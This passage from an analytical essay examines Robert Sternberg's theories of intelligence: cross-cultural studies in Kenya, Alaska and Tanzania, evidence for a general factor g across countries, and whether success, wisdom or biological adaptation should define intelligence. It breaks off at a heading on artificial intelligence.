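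Both sides can cite this result. The Luo have a word for roughly what IQ tests measure, so the idea is not peculiar to the West. They also have three words for qualities that the tests miss but that they consider part of a child's intelligence. Other African languages use one word for both kinds of quality. According to *Is Non-Conformity Weird?*, *nzelu* in rural Zambia covers both intellectual ability and social responsibility, and the Kokwet of Kenya consider helpfulness and obedience key parts of *ngom*.

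These differences can affect how teachers judge children. In research by Sternberg and Lynn Okagaki in the United States, teachers' ideas of a smart child were closer to those of Asian American and European American parents than to those of Latino parents. The teachers rated the Asian American and European American children as more intelligent, on average, than the Latino children.

Russell Warne, a psychologist then at Utah Valley University, and his student Cassidy Burningham see little scientific value in such surveys. In *Spearman's g Found in 31 Non-Western Nations* (2019), they argue that if folk beliefs were evidence about the nature of intelligence, widespread belief in elves and goblins would be evidence that they exist. In his 2019 Hypothes.is annotations of the article, Warne quotes a similar remark by Linda Gottfredson, who thought lay beliefs could suggest hypotheses but not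 confirm them.

A survey cannot reveal how abilities are organized in the mind. But the meaning of the word "intelligence" depends partly on how people use it, and surveys are the obvious evidence for that. Beliefs about intelligence also affect what adults teach. If Luo parents value respect and practical skill, their children will probably get more practice in those than in vocabulary.

### Herbal medicine in Kenya

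Sternberg's best-known study outside the United States began when Kate Nokes, a parasitologist, told him that children in rural Kenya could name 80, 90 or even 100 herbal medicines. Most of the children have parasitic infections at any given time, which can keep them from school or work. In the village of Usenge, near Kisumu, children use their knowledge of the medicines about once a week to treat themselves or others.

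The researchers wrote a test of this tacit knowledge in which children had to identify medicines and know where they come from, what they treat and how much to take. In one question, a small child has had a sore throat, a headache and a fever for three days, and the test-taker has to decide which of five herbal treatments would help. Three are correct. The researchers scored answers according to what villagers believe, though at least some of the medicines appear to work.

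The participants in *The relationship between academic and practical intelligence* (Sternberg, 2001) were 43 boys and 42 girls aged 12 to 15. They took Raven's Coloured Progressive Matrices, in which people complete abstract patterns, and vocabulary tests in English and in Dholuo, the language they spoke at home.

Children's knowledge of herbal medicines did not correlate with their scores on the matrices test. It correlated at −0.31 with their combined vocabulary score in the two languages, so children who knew more about medicines tended to know fewer words. Sternberg had expected a weak positive correlation at most. The pattern remained after the researchers allowed for the families' social and economic status. Poor English does not easily explain it either, since the vocabulary score included the children's own language.

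A correlation of −0.31 accounts for only about 10 percent of the differences between children, and with 85 children the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from −0.1 to −0.5. But even a weak negative correlation is unusual, because scores on mental tests nearly always correlate positively.

### Why was the correlation negative?

Sternberg has offered two explanations for the result, both involving schooling. In 2005, he emphasized that children who are busy learning about plants have less time for schoolwork. Many children in Usenge leave school early and will spend their lives farming or doing other work that makes little use of schooling, and their families teach them what they will need. In 2017, he emphasized which children stayed in school. The anthropologists on the team, Wenzel Geissler and Ruth Prince, had observed that adults chose the children they considered most competent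 as apprentices, which took them out of school. The children who remained went on learning vocabulary.

In the first account, how children spend their time causes the difference in skill, while in the second, the difference comes first and determines how they spend their time. Researchers could tell the two apart by testing children before any of them became apprentices and again a few years later.

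Neither account requires academic and practical intelligence to be separate abilities. As a simplified example, suppose that what a child knows depends equally on general ability and on time:

vocabulary = ability + time spent on schoolwork

herbal knowledge = ability + time spent on village skills

If all children have the same total time, and their ability is unrelated to how they divide it, the correlation between the two kinds of knowledge is

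r = (variance of ability − variance of time) ÷ (variance of ability + variance of time)

where the variance is the square of the standard deviation. The correlation is negative whenever children differ more in how they spend their time than in ability. It would be −0.31 if the variance of time were 1.9 times the variance of ability. General ability would still correlate at 0.59 with both vocabulary and herbal knowledge.

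The matrices are harder to explain this way. If they measured ability alone, they should also have correlated with herbal knowledge at about 0.59, but they did not correlate with it at all. However, schooling probably raises matrix scores as well. Sternberg points out that scores on such tests have risen more over the generations than scores on other tests, although psychologists once thought such tests were free of cultural influence. In the example, if an hour of school raised matrix scores about half as much as it raised vocabulary scores, the effects of ability and time would cancel out and the correlation between matrix scores and herbal knowledge would be zero.

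Illness could also produce the negative correlation. A child who is often sick misses lessons and has more chances to learn about medicines. Controlling for family income and status would remove only part of this effect, since children in equally poor families can differ greatly in health.

Sternberg suggests, based on the study, that g may tell us more about patterns of schooling than about the structure of the mind. He reasons that Western schools teach many subjects at once, so a child who does well improves in all the areas that an intelligence test samples, while an apprentice learns one trade. One village and one unusual test are not enough to support this hypothesis. The study does show that a teacher in Usenge could not use a Western test to find the children who had learned the most outside school.

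### Hunting and fishing in Alaska

Grigorenko and colleagues ran a larger study among the Yup'ik, the largest Native group in Alaska. They compared 136 adolescents from six villages, where families get much of their food by hunting and fishing, with 125 from Dillingham. Sternberg calls the Dillingham group urban, but the town has only about 2,500 people.

The researchers and local residents wrote 36 multiple-choice questions about everyday Yup'ik life. The questions tested whether adolescents knew, for example, that a storm is coming if a ptarmigan, a kind of grouse, has a pouch full of food when a hunter picks it up, or that a wolverine trap should be set on a slanted tree. The adolescents also took Cattell's nonverbal test and an English vocabulary test.

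| Average score | Village boys | Town boys | Village girls | Town girls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cattell's test (46 questions) | 28.6 | 31.4 | 28.4 | 30.5 |
| Vocabulary (64 questions) | 32.0 | 42.1 | 34.0 | 38.2 |
| Yup'ik knowledge (36 questions) | 18.6 | 15.1 | 17.4 | 15.1 |

The town adolescents did better on both conventional tests, and the village adolescents did better on the Yup'ik test. This result strongly supports the claim that environments reward different skills, though it is not very surprising.

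The researchers also wanted to know whether the scores predicted anything that the Yup'ik value. After more than 30 interviews, they asked adults and classmates to compare adolescents in groups of three. The raters chose the best thinker, the one most respectful of elders, and the best hunter among the boys or the best at household skills among the girls.

The Yup'ik test was clearly better at predicting hunting skill. Its two parts, on sea and land, correlated with a boy's reputation as a hunter at 0.39 and 0.35, while the parts of the conventional tests correlated between −0.20 and 0.04. In the villages, the Yup'ik test also better predicted who was considered a good thinker, defined in the question as someone who finds new solutions and "uses the mind to survive". But it did not predict girls' household skills in the sample as a whole, whereas some parts of the conventional tests did,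 with correlations of up to 0.27. The Yup'ik test had many questions about hunting and fishing, so it may have missed what girls were learning.

The correlations between the tests are less favorable to Sternberg. In the whole sample, Yup'ik knowledge was only weakly related to scores on the conventional tests, as he would expect. But among village adolescents alone, the two parts of the Yup'ik test correlated with the two vocabulary forms at 0.31 to 0.37, or almost 0.5 after correction for the tests' unreliability. The researchers estimated the correlation at 0.66 using a statistical model, though they warn that the sample was small and the finding needs replication.

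Combining the two groups hides this relationship, because village adolescents know more about hunting and fewer English words than town adolescents do. Within the villages, nearly everyone can learn about traps and weather, so their scores depend more on how well they learn. Differences between village and town children mostly reflect their opportunities to learn. The same could be true in Usenge if some of the children were preparing for village life and others for more schooling.

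Sternberg and his colleagues also used local knowledge in teaching. They taught Yup'ik children about perimeter and area using either a textbook or the racks on which their families dry fish. The children who worked with fish racks learned more. Familiar material apparently helped them use abilities they already had, which fits Sternberg's view that people in different cultures use the same mental processes in different contexts.

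### Is local knowledge intelligence?

Sternberg asks readers to imagine an intelligence test in which the examiner hands them a rifle and gives them three hours to shoot as much game as they can. Most psychologists would do badly and call the test unfair. He thinks a paper test can seem just as strange to someone who lives by hunting.

The example also supports his critics. A professor who fails at hunting has probably never learned to hunt, and few people would call the professor unintelligent. Likewise, a Kenyan child's knowledge of 90 medicines may mainly show that somebody taught the child about them.

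Grigorenko and colleagues anticipated the objection that folk knowledge should not "count" as intelligence. They replied that villagers depend on it to survive, and asked what intelligence could be about if not individual differences in everyday survival skills. Their reply shows that the knowledge is valuable, but it is a weak argument for calling it intelligence, since people can also survive by following a neighbor's instructions.

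A better reply is that conventional tests also measure knowledge. Psychologists accept vocabulary as a sign of intelligence because people who have heard roughly the same words differ in how many they have worked out and remembered. Herbal knowledge could also be a sign of intelligence among children who have had roughly equal chances to learn it. Both kinds of test mislead when those chances differ widely, which is a problem both for giving an English vocabulary test in a Yup'ik village and for interpreting the herbal scores in Usenge.

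### Testing, teaching and testing again

One way to reduce the effect of unequal opportunity is to teach people during the test, a method called dynamic testing. Sternberg and his colleagues used it in a study of 358 schoolchildren in Tanzania. The children sorted objects, solved logic problems, and played a version of twenty questions in which they had to find the answer with as few questions as possible. Some children then had a short lesson in how to approach such problems and took a second version of the test. A control group took both versions without the lesson.

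The children who had the lesson improved significantly on all three tasks. Their rank order also changed. First and second scores correlated at about 0.8 in the control group, but only about 0.3 among the children who had the lesson. If scores follow a bell curve, then of every 100 children who first scored above their group's average, about 80 would do so again without the lesson, but only about 60 with it.

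The low correlation between the two tests is unlikely to mean that the second was unreliable, because the scores after the lesson correlated more strongly than the scores before it with the children's results on other cognitive tests. The first test apparently measured, to a large extent, whether children understood what the examiner wanted. Where children rarely take such tests, a single low score is therefore poor evidence that a child cannot learn to solve the problems.

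This result fits the idea of a general ability (g) quite well, since the second scores were better partly because they agreed more with other tests. It is a reason not to trust a single score from an unfamiliar test, but it is not evidence against g.

A low score can also reflect poor health. When Sternberg and his colleagues tested children several times, those without parasites improved more than infected children, and infected children given medicine improved more than those given a placebo.

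The Tanzanian study is also relevant to an older finding about reasoning. In the 1930s, the Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria told peasants in Uzbekistan that there are no camels in Germany and that a certain city is in Germany, then asked whether there were camels in the city. Some could repeat the problem exactly but said they did not know, because they had never seen German villages. They may have been unable to reason from the premises, or they may have thought it foolish to make claims about a place they had never visited. A short lesson improved performance on logic problems in Tanzania, so unfamiliarity with this kind of question is probably a large part of the explanation.

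### Does g appear outside the West?

Warne and Burningham registered their methods in advance, then searched for test results from poorer, non-Western countries. RIOT IQ's *Is Intelligence Just A Western Concept?* (2025), a first-person account on the website of a company that sells intelligence tests, reports that they found 97 datasets covering 50,103 people in 31 countries. In 71 datasets, the analysis immediately produced a single general factor. In 23 of the other 26, it first produced several factors, which themselves shared a general factor.

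Some of these data came from researchers who doubt the importance of g, including Sternberg. Warne considers this particularly strong evidence because skeptics had the most reason to include tests that would not fit. Individual studies also agree with the finding. *A Demonstration of The Positive Manifold of Cognitive Test Inter-correlations* reports that all 55 correlations among 11 tests were positive in a sample of 217 adults in Ecuador.

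Warne and Burningham also found problems in the Kenyan research. The studies of herbal medicine and Luo concepts evidently involved the same children, though neither article says so, and they are therefore not independent evidence. The correlations in the second article were also inconsistent with one another, which would be impossible if every child had a score on every measure. For example, if A correlates at 0.9 with both B and C, then B and C must correlate at 0.62 or more. Such inconsistencies can arise innocently when some scores are missing and each correlation comes from a slightly different group of children. Warne writes in his notes that the matter was never fully explained.

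The 31-country study makes it very unlikely that g is just a product of Western culture. It is weaker evidence against Sternberg's suggestion about schooling, because all these countries have Western-style schools. The best test of that suggestion would be to look for g among adults who never went to school. Holden and Tanenbaum (2023), in *Modern Assessments of Intelligence Must Be Fair and Equitable*, also accept that positive correlations appear in many cultures, but attribute them to overlapping processes rather than a single general ability.

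Warne and Burningham also warn that their findings don't show whether people in one society are more intelligent than people in another. To compare levels, researchers would first have to show that the questions work the same way in both places.

### Relativism and universal processes

Berry called his position "radical cultural relativism". On this view, if Luo adults count respect as part of intelligence, a psychologist has no neutral basis for saying it isn't. The psychologist has to start with the Luo concept and should not expect to find the same abilities in Taiwan.

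Berry commented on Sternberg's theory twice in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*. In 1980, when the theory consisted only of mental components, his title called the cultural universality of any theory of intelligence "an open question". In 1984, after Sternberg had added the contextual subtheory, Berry titled his second comment *Cultural relativism comes in from the cold*.

Sternberg only partly agrees with him. He thinks culture determines which behavior is intelligent, but not the mental processes that produce it. For instance, he analyzes the question about the sick child in Usenge with the same components he uses for puzzles. A child answering it has to pick out the relevant symptoms, compare them with what he or she already knows, and combine the two to choose a treatment.

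This middle position has a clear advantage over strict relativism. Anyone who says that Western tests fail to measure the intelligence of Kenyan children is using an idea of intelligence that applies to both Kenya and the West. If the Kenyan and Western concepts had nothing in common, *rieko* would have no good translation, and the tests could not be faulted for failing to measure it.

But Sternberg has given little direct evidence that the processes are universal. His analysis of the herbal question describes a child's thinking in terms of components but doesn't show that the child thinks that way. The timing experiments that supported the components used analogies and logic problems, and nobody timed the steps in choosing a medicine in Usenge. His claim is also so general that it is hard to dispute, because it is hard to imagine a culture in which nobody defines a problem or chooses a strategy.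 It is compatible with Nisbett's more specific claim that people in different cultures habitually approach the same problem differently.

In his notes, Warne agrees with Berry that intelligence can look different from one culture to another, but he believes that all humans have g underneath these differences. Sternberg would say almost the same, with components in place of g. The two views may be compatible, since Sternberg once used components to explain g.

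### From cultures to professions

Environments also differ within a single society. In their 2026 article on ships' officers, Yu and colleagues extend Sternberg's argument about culture to professions. Their argument is theoretical, without new data, and they present its extension to aviation, medicine and the military as hypotheses.

They also criticize Sternberg's theory for treating intelligence as a property of an individual mind. They cite the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins, who observed navigation aboard the USS *Palau*, an American warship. Six or seven crew members worked out the ship's position together using charts, compasses and logbooks, and no one did the whole calculation alone. An officer's practical ability may therefore depend partly on how well he or she works with a particular crew and its instruments, which no test of one person alone could measure. Researchers could check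 this by moving officers between crews and measuring how much their performance changes.

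## Can success define intelligence, and who decides what counts as success?

Judging people by success in their own society avoids holding a Kenyan child to the standards of an American school. But success is an awkward basis for defining a mental ability, because it depends partly on money and luck, and people can succeed at things that are trivial or cruel.

### Does intelligence explain success?

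If intelligence simply means the ability to reach one's goals, it explains little about why people reach them. Most people would say that intelligence helps explain how Ruth, the invented lawyer, became an authority on evictions, but under this definition that means little more than that she reached her goals because she was able to. A would-be doctor in Molière's last play explains in the same way that opium puts people to sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power.

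Such explanations have some content, because they make predictions that could turn out to be wrong. *Extended Intelligence* (Barack and Jaegle, 2022) defines intelligence as a disposition to perform tasks successfully, and compares it to the fragility of glass. A fragile glass would break if somebody struck it, even if nobody ever does. Likewise, a student who is good at math could solve problems she has never seen. Calling Ruth intelligent therefore implies that her success was not a fluke and that she would probably reach other goals too.

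Sternberg's definition still does not explain how Ruth succeeds. A physicist can explain why glass is fragile by describing its structure, without mentioning broken glasses. Sternberg similarly needs to identify features of Ruth's thinking that researchers could detect without knowing how her career went. The analytical, creative and practical abilities in his theory are candidates. By his definition, intelligence has to help people succeed, but creative ability might not. Persistence and good contacts might matter far more.

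In his 1988 review, Baron also complained that Sternberg relied too much on outward success. Sternberg answered in Education Week's *Letter to the Editor* (1988) that he had never used measures of success to develop the theory. He used them only afterwards, as an outside check on his tests.

This was a good answer at the time, because Sternberg still defined intelligence by how people deal with their environments. Once he made success part of the definition in the 1990s, the same studies had to be interpreted differently. A correlation between STAT scores and success is now evidence that the STAT measures intelligence, but it can no longer be evidence that intelligence helps people succeed, because the definition already guarantees that.

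Sternberg also accuses users of IQ tests of circular reasoning. In *A Theory of Adaptive Intelligence and Its Relation to General Intelligence* (2019), he objects that psychologists check new intelligence tests against old ones, which assumes that the old ones measure intelligence. Nor does he accept that the tests measure intelligence because children's scores rise with age or because scores predict several kinds of success. He points out that the number of adult teeth also rises with age in children, and that height also predicts success.

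The point about height is fair, but it also applies to Sternberg's own tests, which he has defended by showing that they predict grades, salaries and health. If predicting success does not make height a form of intelligence, it does not make tacit knowledge one either.

### Equal ability, unequal opportunity

Suppose Ruth had a law school classmate, Dana, with the same abilities and goal. When Ruth took her large pay cut to work in legal aid, her husband's salary covered the mortgage. Dana had student debts and a sick mother to support, so she stayed at a firm that represents landlords. At 44, Ruth has written the handbook on evictions, while Dana hasn't written anything.

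If their progress is the measure of intelligence, Ruth is more intelligent than Dana, even though they are assumed to be equally able. Sternberg's definition includes the phrase "given one's sociocultural context", which helps when comparing a lawyer with a Yup'ik hunter. It does not help here, because Ruth and Dana belong to the same society and profession, and Dana's debts and her mother's illness are her own circumstances.

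Sternberg could count all of a person's circumstances as context. Dana would then be compared only with people who have similar debts and families, and she may have done as well as any of them. But the more circumstances count, the fewer people she can be compared with, until no one is left.

Barack and Jaegle discuss a similar problem, in which even the time of day could count as a new context. They reply that only some changes in circumstances matter, but they take no position on which ones, so their reply doesn't settle Dana's case.

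In the augmented theory, Sternberg asks whether people achieve their goals "to the extent possible". But what was possible for Dana depends partly on her ability, which the definition was supposed to establish.

A better reply is that intelligence is an ability, and a person can have an ability without being able to show it. A fragile glass packed in fluff is still fragile, even though it will not break when struck. Dana's debts and family duties would be the fluff. On this reading, she is as intelligent as Ruth but has had little chance to show it. However, this makes success much weaker evidence of intelligence.

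Success can be weak evidence of ability. Suppose a lawyer becomes an authority on evictions by winning one major appeal, and Ruth and Dana each have a 20 percent chance of winning any appeal they take on. If Ruth can afford five appeals and Dana only one, Ruth's chance of winning at least one is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67 percent, while Dana's is 20 percent. Somebody who saw only the results would probably conclude that Ruth was the better lawyer. Wins per attempt would be a fairer measure, but most people get too few attempts at their largest goals for that rate to be reliable.

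Barack and Jaegle go further on the importance of circumstances, arguing that intelligence belongs to a person and a context together, and that comparing people across contexts makes no sense. They imagine three people with Alzheimer's disease trying to find their way. One eventually reaches a museum in Manhattan thanks to the regular street grid, and another gets there more efficiently with a notebook. The third, who has lost his phone in the woods, can only wander at random.

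This resembles Sternberg's later description of intelligence as an interaction between a person, a task and a situation. The position is consistent, but it makes it hard to say what is wrong with Dana's case. Anyone who thinks that poverty or discrimination wastes talent has to treat talent as something that belongs to the person.

Standardized tests reduce the effect of unequal circumstances by giving everyone the same problems and the same time. They cannot make up for years of unequal schooling, but a test-taker's mortgage does not affect her score. Commenting on Sternberg's theory in 1984, the psychologist Barry Zimmerman called the conflict between contextual and psychometric descriptions of intelligence "fundamental". There is certainly a trade-off, since an examiner cannot observe people in identical conditions and in their own conditions at the same time.

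Discrimination also affects what people want. In a country that bars women from becoming judges, one woman may try to become one anyway and fail, while another learns to want only what she can have. Philosophers call the second woman's wishes adaptive preferences. She comes closer to achieving her goals, but it would be perverse to call her more intelligent for that. Sternberg can reply that intelligence also includes shaping one's environment, so the first woman deserves credit for fighting the ban. But he would then have to judge how well she fought it as well as whether she succeeded.

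### Easy goals

A person can also succeed by aiming low. Baron had proposed looking at the thinking that helps people reach their own goals, whatever they are. In his letter to Education Week, Sternberg asked whether we should call a student intelligent if he wants only to scrape through his courses and does so. He also mentioned a scientist whose theory doesn't work but who isn't bothered by it. He concluded that personal standards alone are too limited, and that judgments should ideally use both the individual's standards and society's.

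By the end of the 1990s, however, Sternberg had adopted the individual's own definition of success. The student who barely passes is therefore a problem for his later theory.

The theory offers two partial answers. First, a person's goals, taken together, should form a coherent story of what they want from life. A student who barely passes because he spends his nights building a company may be using his time well, while one who barely passes and has no other plans is not. Second, successfully intelligent people make the most of their strengths, so someone who coasts falls short even if he is content.

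These answers do not cover people who have good reasons for wanting little. A gifted mathematician might want only to keep bees, keep them competently and be happy. If she is less intelligent than a colleague who struggles with a famous problem, then intelligence requires ambition, but if she is more intelligent, then people can make themselves more intelligent by wanting less.

Giving more credit for goals that few people can reach would require a common scale of difficulty, and Sternberg wanted to avoid ranking a judge's goals against a novelist's. It seems more sensible to ask what the beekeeper could achieve if she wanted other things. Intelligence would then be the ability to reach many possible goals, including ones a person does not have. This solves the problem of easy goals, but it brings the definition much closer to the general capacity that defenders of IQ have in mind.

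### Motivation, personality and knowledge

Reaching difficult goals usually takes persistence and knowledge as well as good reasoning. Sternberg includes "skills and dispositions" in his account, which invites the objection that he counts everything that leads to success as intelligence. He accepts that some of his tests look more like achievement tests, but since he regards all abilities as developing expertise, he sees no clear-cut distinction between achievement and intelligence.

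The boundary is blurred but can still be useful. A researcher can reasonably ask whether Ruth solved a legal problem by reasoning well or because she already knew the answer.

Barack and Jaegle suggest a way to separate motivation from intelligence. They write that an intelligent agent performs a task successfully when it is motivated to and conditions allow. Motivation is then like the blow that breaks a fragile glass. Two lawyers can be equally intelligent even if only one cares about her work, just as two glasses can be equally fragile even if only one is struck.

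This works well for effort but less well for choosing what to work toward. Ruth had to work out that she had taken her goals from her father, which required thought and some honesty about herself. There is therefore a better case for counting self-knowledge as part of intelligence than for counting stamina.

How much a definition of intelligence should include also depends on what the concept is for. Baron pointed out that people use the word in two incompatible ways. They treat intelligence as innate potential when they call a child with high grades and an average IQ an "overachiever", but as a goal of education when they welcome a rise in aptitude scores. If the tests measured innate potential, higher scores without higher grades would be bad news, because schools would be achieving no more with more able students.

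Baron wanted separate theories for intelligence as innate potential and intelligence as an aim of education. Persistence and knowledge make no sense as parts of innate potential, but they could well be part of what education should aim for. Sternberg's definition is more convincing as a description of that aim, and this reading also fits his view that people develop their abilities.

### What makes a goal worthwhile?

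If some goals are not good enough, the individual cannot have the last word on success. In one sentence from 2005, Sternberg says that an evaluation of intelligence should focus "not on what goal is chosen" but on whether the person has chosen a "worthwhile" set of goals. But judging whether goals are worthwhile requires looking at what they are.

A swindler could fit every part of Sternberg's definition of successful intelligence except the word "worthwhile". Suppose he sells pensioners shares in a gold mine that does not exist. He has wanted to be rich since childhood and has arranged his life around it. He writes badly, so he pays somebody else to write his brochures. When the police start investigating him, he moves to another country. He invented the scheme himself, found its weak points before anybody else did, and is very persuasive.

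A successful tyrant is highly intelligent if "worthwhile" goals are the ones he values himself, but probably not if they are the ones his society values. Social approval is a poor standard for a tyrant, though, because he can use the schools and newspapers to make the public approve of his goals. A dissident in that country would then count as less intelligent for having goals that the public had learned to despise.

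Baron similarly objected to judging people by outward success, which he thought would give "the status quo the standing of scientific theory". In his examples from Sternberg's own research, successful middle managers thought that a willingness to take extraordinary risks without hesitation did more for their reputation than critical thinking, and successful academics found out which publications would help their careers. Baron accepted that such knowledge might help people please colleagues or win tenure, but wondered whether it predicted useful products, new knowledge or good teaching.

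Sternberg replied that no single standard of success is right, which is why he used several. Using several is sensible for checking a test, but it does not settle cases in which the standards conflict, such as that of a swindler who succeeds by his own standard and fails by society's.

"Worthwhile" could also mean morally good, whatever the person or the society thinks. This excludes the tyrant as well as the swindler. But psychologists would then have to settle moral questions, such as whether Ruth's old firm does worthwhile work when it evicts tenants, before they could assess anybody's intelligence. Sternberg asks, but does not answer, whether a lawyer who gets murderers acquitted on technicalities is successful, and in what sense.

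The simplest solution is to say that the swindler and the tyrant are both intelligent and wicked. Sternberg came close to this in 2005, when he wrote that people can use practical intelligence to benefit themselves at the expense of others. He argued that psychologists should therefore study wisdom in its own right, "in addition to practical or even successful intelligence". If wisdom is a separate quality, the definition of intelligence does not need the word "worthwhile".

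### Why intelligent people act foolishly

In the same article, Sternberg describes five characteristics of people who are smart but foolish:

- Unrealistic optimism. They think they are so clever that whatever they do will work out in the end.
- Egocentrism. Years of rewards have made them lose sight of other people's interests. Sternberg's examples are Richard Nixon in the Watergate scandal and Bill Clinton in the scandal over his affair with Monica Lewinsky.
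- A sense of omniscience. They know a lot about one field and start to act as experts in others.
- A sense of omnipotence. They hold powerful positions and forget that their power has limits.
- A sense of invulnerability. They expect that nobody will find them out, or that they will escape punishment. Sternberg mentions the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom.

The list is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. Sternberg's examples are all people or companies whose failures were already known when he chose them. There may be many equally overconfident executives whose companies did well. To show that intelligent people are especially prone to these errors, researchers would have to measure overconfidence in people of high and low ability before anyone knew how their careers would turn out.

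Foolishness of this kind also tends to make people fail by their own standards. Nixon wanted to remain president but had to resign over Watergate, which already counts as a failure under the original definition of successful intelligence. A swindler who gets caught may well be foolish in Sternberg's sense, but a careful one who retires rich is not obviously foolish.

### The balance theory of wisdom

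Sternberg's balance theory of wisdom, published in 1998, deals better with the careful swindler. It defines wisdom as using one's tacit knowledge, guided by values, to achieve a common good. A wise person balances their own interests, those of other people, and those of the wider community or environment. They also balance adapting to their surroundings, shaping them and selecting new ones. Sternberg later added that wise people consider both the short and the long term.

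For example, a landlord offers one of Ruth's clients a generous settlement if she drops her case. The client would get money she needs now, but a court ruling could help thousands of other tenants later and would greatly improve Ruth's reputation. A wise lawyer notices that her ambition gives her a reason to prefer going to court, doesn't let it influence her advice, and perhaps looks for a settlement that also changes how the landlord treats other tenants.

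The theory lists the interests Ruth should consider but does not specify how much weight to give each one. Values are supposed to guide the balance, so people with different values will strike it differently. A tyrant may sincerely believe that he serves the common good. The theory is therefore more useful for showing that the swindler leaves out the pensioners' interests than for settling real disagreements.

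Sternberg later made wisdom part of his augmented theory, so that using abilities for harmful ends would lower a person's overall intelligence. He now considers this solution only partly successful. He imagines someone who invents a weapon that could destroy civilization, makes sure it works, and arranges to deliver it flawlessly. With invented scores of 140 each for creative, analytical and practical ability and 60 for wisdom, this person would still average 120.

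The problem would disappear if high intelligence required wisdom, because no amount of creativity could make up for a lack of wisdom. But psychologists could no longer call the weapon maker both brilliant and dangerous without contradicting the definition.

### Adaptive intelligence

In 2019, Sternberg proposed a more drastic change. Most definitions of intelligence mention adapting to one's environment, and he argued that psychologists should take "adapting" in its biological sense. Adaptive intelligence is the intelligence people use for biological adaptation, which in humans always takes place within a culture. He developed the idea in his 2021 book *Adaptive Intelligence*. Under this view, behavior is successful if it helps humans and other species survive and do well.

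Sternberg keeps his broad view of adaptation, which includes shaping and selecting environments. Otherwise, cockroaches would be among the most intelligent animals because they have survived for about 300 million years, even though they have only a limited ability to change their environment or find a new one.

Sternberg finds it paradoxical that average IQs rose by 30 points during the twentieth century while humans were changing the climate, building nuclear weapons, and overusing antibiotics until some stopped working. He notes that air pollution has been linked to about 4.2 million deaths a year. He also cites evidence that general intelligence and scientific literacy are poor predictors of people's views on climate change. He compares humanity to the people of Krypton, Superman's home planet, who ignored a scientist's warning that the planet was about to explode. He does not think they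 behaved intelligently, however well they might have done on a Kryptonian intelligence test.

Sternberg considers whether advanced civilizations naturally destroy themselves, which some people have suggested as the reason no aliens have visited Earth. He replies that skills which destroy a species should not be called intelligence. He also considers whether greed and short-term thinking cause the destruction, and intelligence has little to do with it. He concedes that this may be largely correct for general intelligence. But he argues that adaptive intelligence "by definition" requires behavior that leads to the survival of the species or of one's genes, so greedy behavior that ruins the planet shows a lack of it.

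This brings back the problem of circularity. If adaptive intelligence is defined to include keeping the planet habitable, a lack of it cannot explain why people fail to do so, though greed could.

The paradox also depends on treating humanity as a single person. Suppose each of 10,000 households in a town can save $100 a year by switching to a cheap, dirty fuel. Each switch causes $300 of damage, spread evenly over the town, so the household's own share is 3 cents and it gains $99.97, whatever its neighbors do. If all of them switch, each saves $100 but suffers $300 of damage, leaving it $200 worse off even though nobody has miscalculated. The town needs a tax or a rule about fuel, and until it has one, more intelligent households might still burn the dirty fuel.

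Sternberg's use of biology is also doubtful. He quotes a definition of adaptation as the process by which natural selection fits a species to its environment. But psychologists who define intelligence as adaptation usually mean a different process, in which people cope with new circumstances during their lives. He also writes that evolutionary biologists scarcely pay attention to individuals, but since the 1960s most of them have explained adaptations by how they benefit individuals or genes, and only rarely by how they benefit the species.

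He says that it makes no difference to his argument whether the species or one's own genes are at risk, but it can. A tyrant who kills thousands of people and fathers hundreds of children is extremely successful at passing on his genes but does the species no good.

Sternberg finds some support in how specialists define intellectual disability. The American Association on Intellectual and Developmental Disabilities requires significant limitations both in intellectual functioning, such as reasoning and learning, and in adaptive behavior, so a low test score alone is not enough for a diagnosis. But the association defines adaptive behavior as everyday conceptual, social and practical skills, not as preserving the species. It also treats adaptive behavior as separate from intelligence, which suggests that psychologists can take both seriously without merging them.

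### Should intelligence include values?

People who want to keep values out of intelligence can appeal to a long tradition. The philosopher David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that we can use reason to work out how to get what we want, but not to decide what to want. He wrote that it would not be contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the world to a scratch on one's finger. The psychologist Howard Gardner, who like Sternberg thinks that IQ tests measure too little, has also argued that intelligence is morally neutral. For example, Goethe and the Nazi propagandist Joseph Goebbels were both highly skilled in German but used it for very different ends.

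This separation also has a practical reason. Intelligence makes a tyrant more dangerous, and his opponents need to be able to say so. If his cruelty lowers his intelligence by definition, they need another word for the ability that makes him a threat.

Sternberg anticipates the objection that preserving the environment is a moral or political matter, and asks why preventing the destruction of the species should involve values when choosing to test people on number series does not. He is right that the choice of test questions involves values, and that psychologists have often used grades or earnings to measure success mainly for convenience. A culture that relied on hunting would measure success differently.

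But choosing which ability to measure is different from approving of the person who has it. An examiner who thinks number series are pointless can still see that somebody has solved one. With adaptive intelligence, though, values often affect the score itself. A hydroelectric dam may reduce air pollution but wipe out a species of fish. An examiner has to decide how much the fish matter before judging whether the engineers acted with adaptive intelligence.

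Sternberg's treatment of honest mistakes further complicates the standard. He grants that when a culture believed something like "burning coal is good for humanity", people who followed the best science of their day may have acted with adaptive intelligence. This is fair to a nineteenth-century engineer who improved the steam engine and could not have known what coal would do to the climate. But it means that the effect on the species no longer determines whether the engineer acted intelligently. That now depends on how well the engineer used the evidence, which is close to Baron's 1988 proposal to look at standards of thinking instead of outward success.

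### Extension or replacement?

Adaptive intelligence keeps much of the earlier theory. In both theories, people adapt to, shape and select environments, and they need analytical, creative and practical skills along with wisdom. Sternberg still thinks schools should teach and assess more than IQ tests cover, but he says tests of creative, practical and wisdom-based skills need further validation before institutions use them for important decisions.

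However, Sternberg has abandoned the standard that gave successful intelligence its name. Under the earlier definition, the lawyer with an IQ of 108 who always wanted a small practice in her home town was highly successful because she had what she wanted. An examiner using the later definition would disregard her satisfaction and have to ask what her work does for other people and the environment. A well-paid manager whose job involves polluting the ocean may have reached every goal he set himself, and Sternberg uses such a manager as an example of what is wrong with judging intelligence by individual success.

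The later concept also applies one standard to everyone. Sternberg had first tied success to what people want within their own culture, but he later presented biological adaptation as what all cultures have in common. This change makes it easier to condemn swindlers and tyrants, but people can no longer define success for themselves.

One concept therefore describes how well people run their own lives, and the other whether what they do is good for life on Earth. Sternberg would have done better to keep both and call the second wisdom, as he did in 2005. Ruth could then be intelligent because she found the work she wanted and became good at it, and wise because she thought about who would live in the apartments.

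## Does the definition apply to artificial intelligence?

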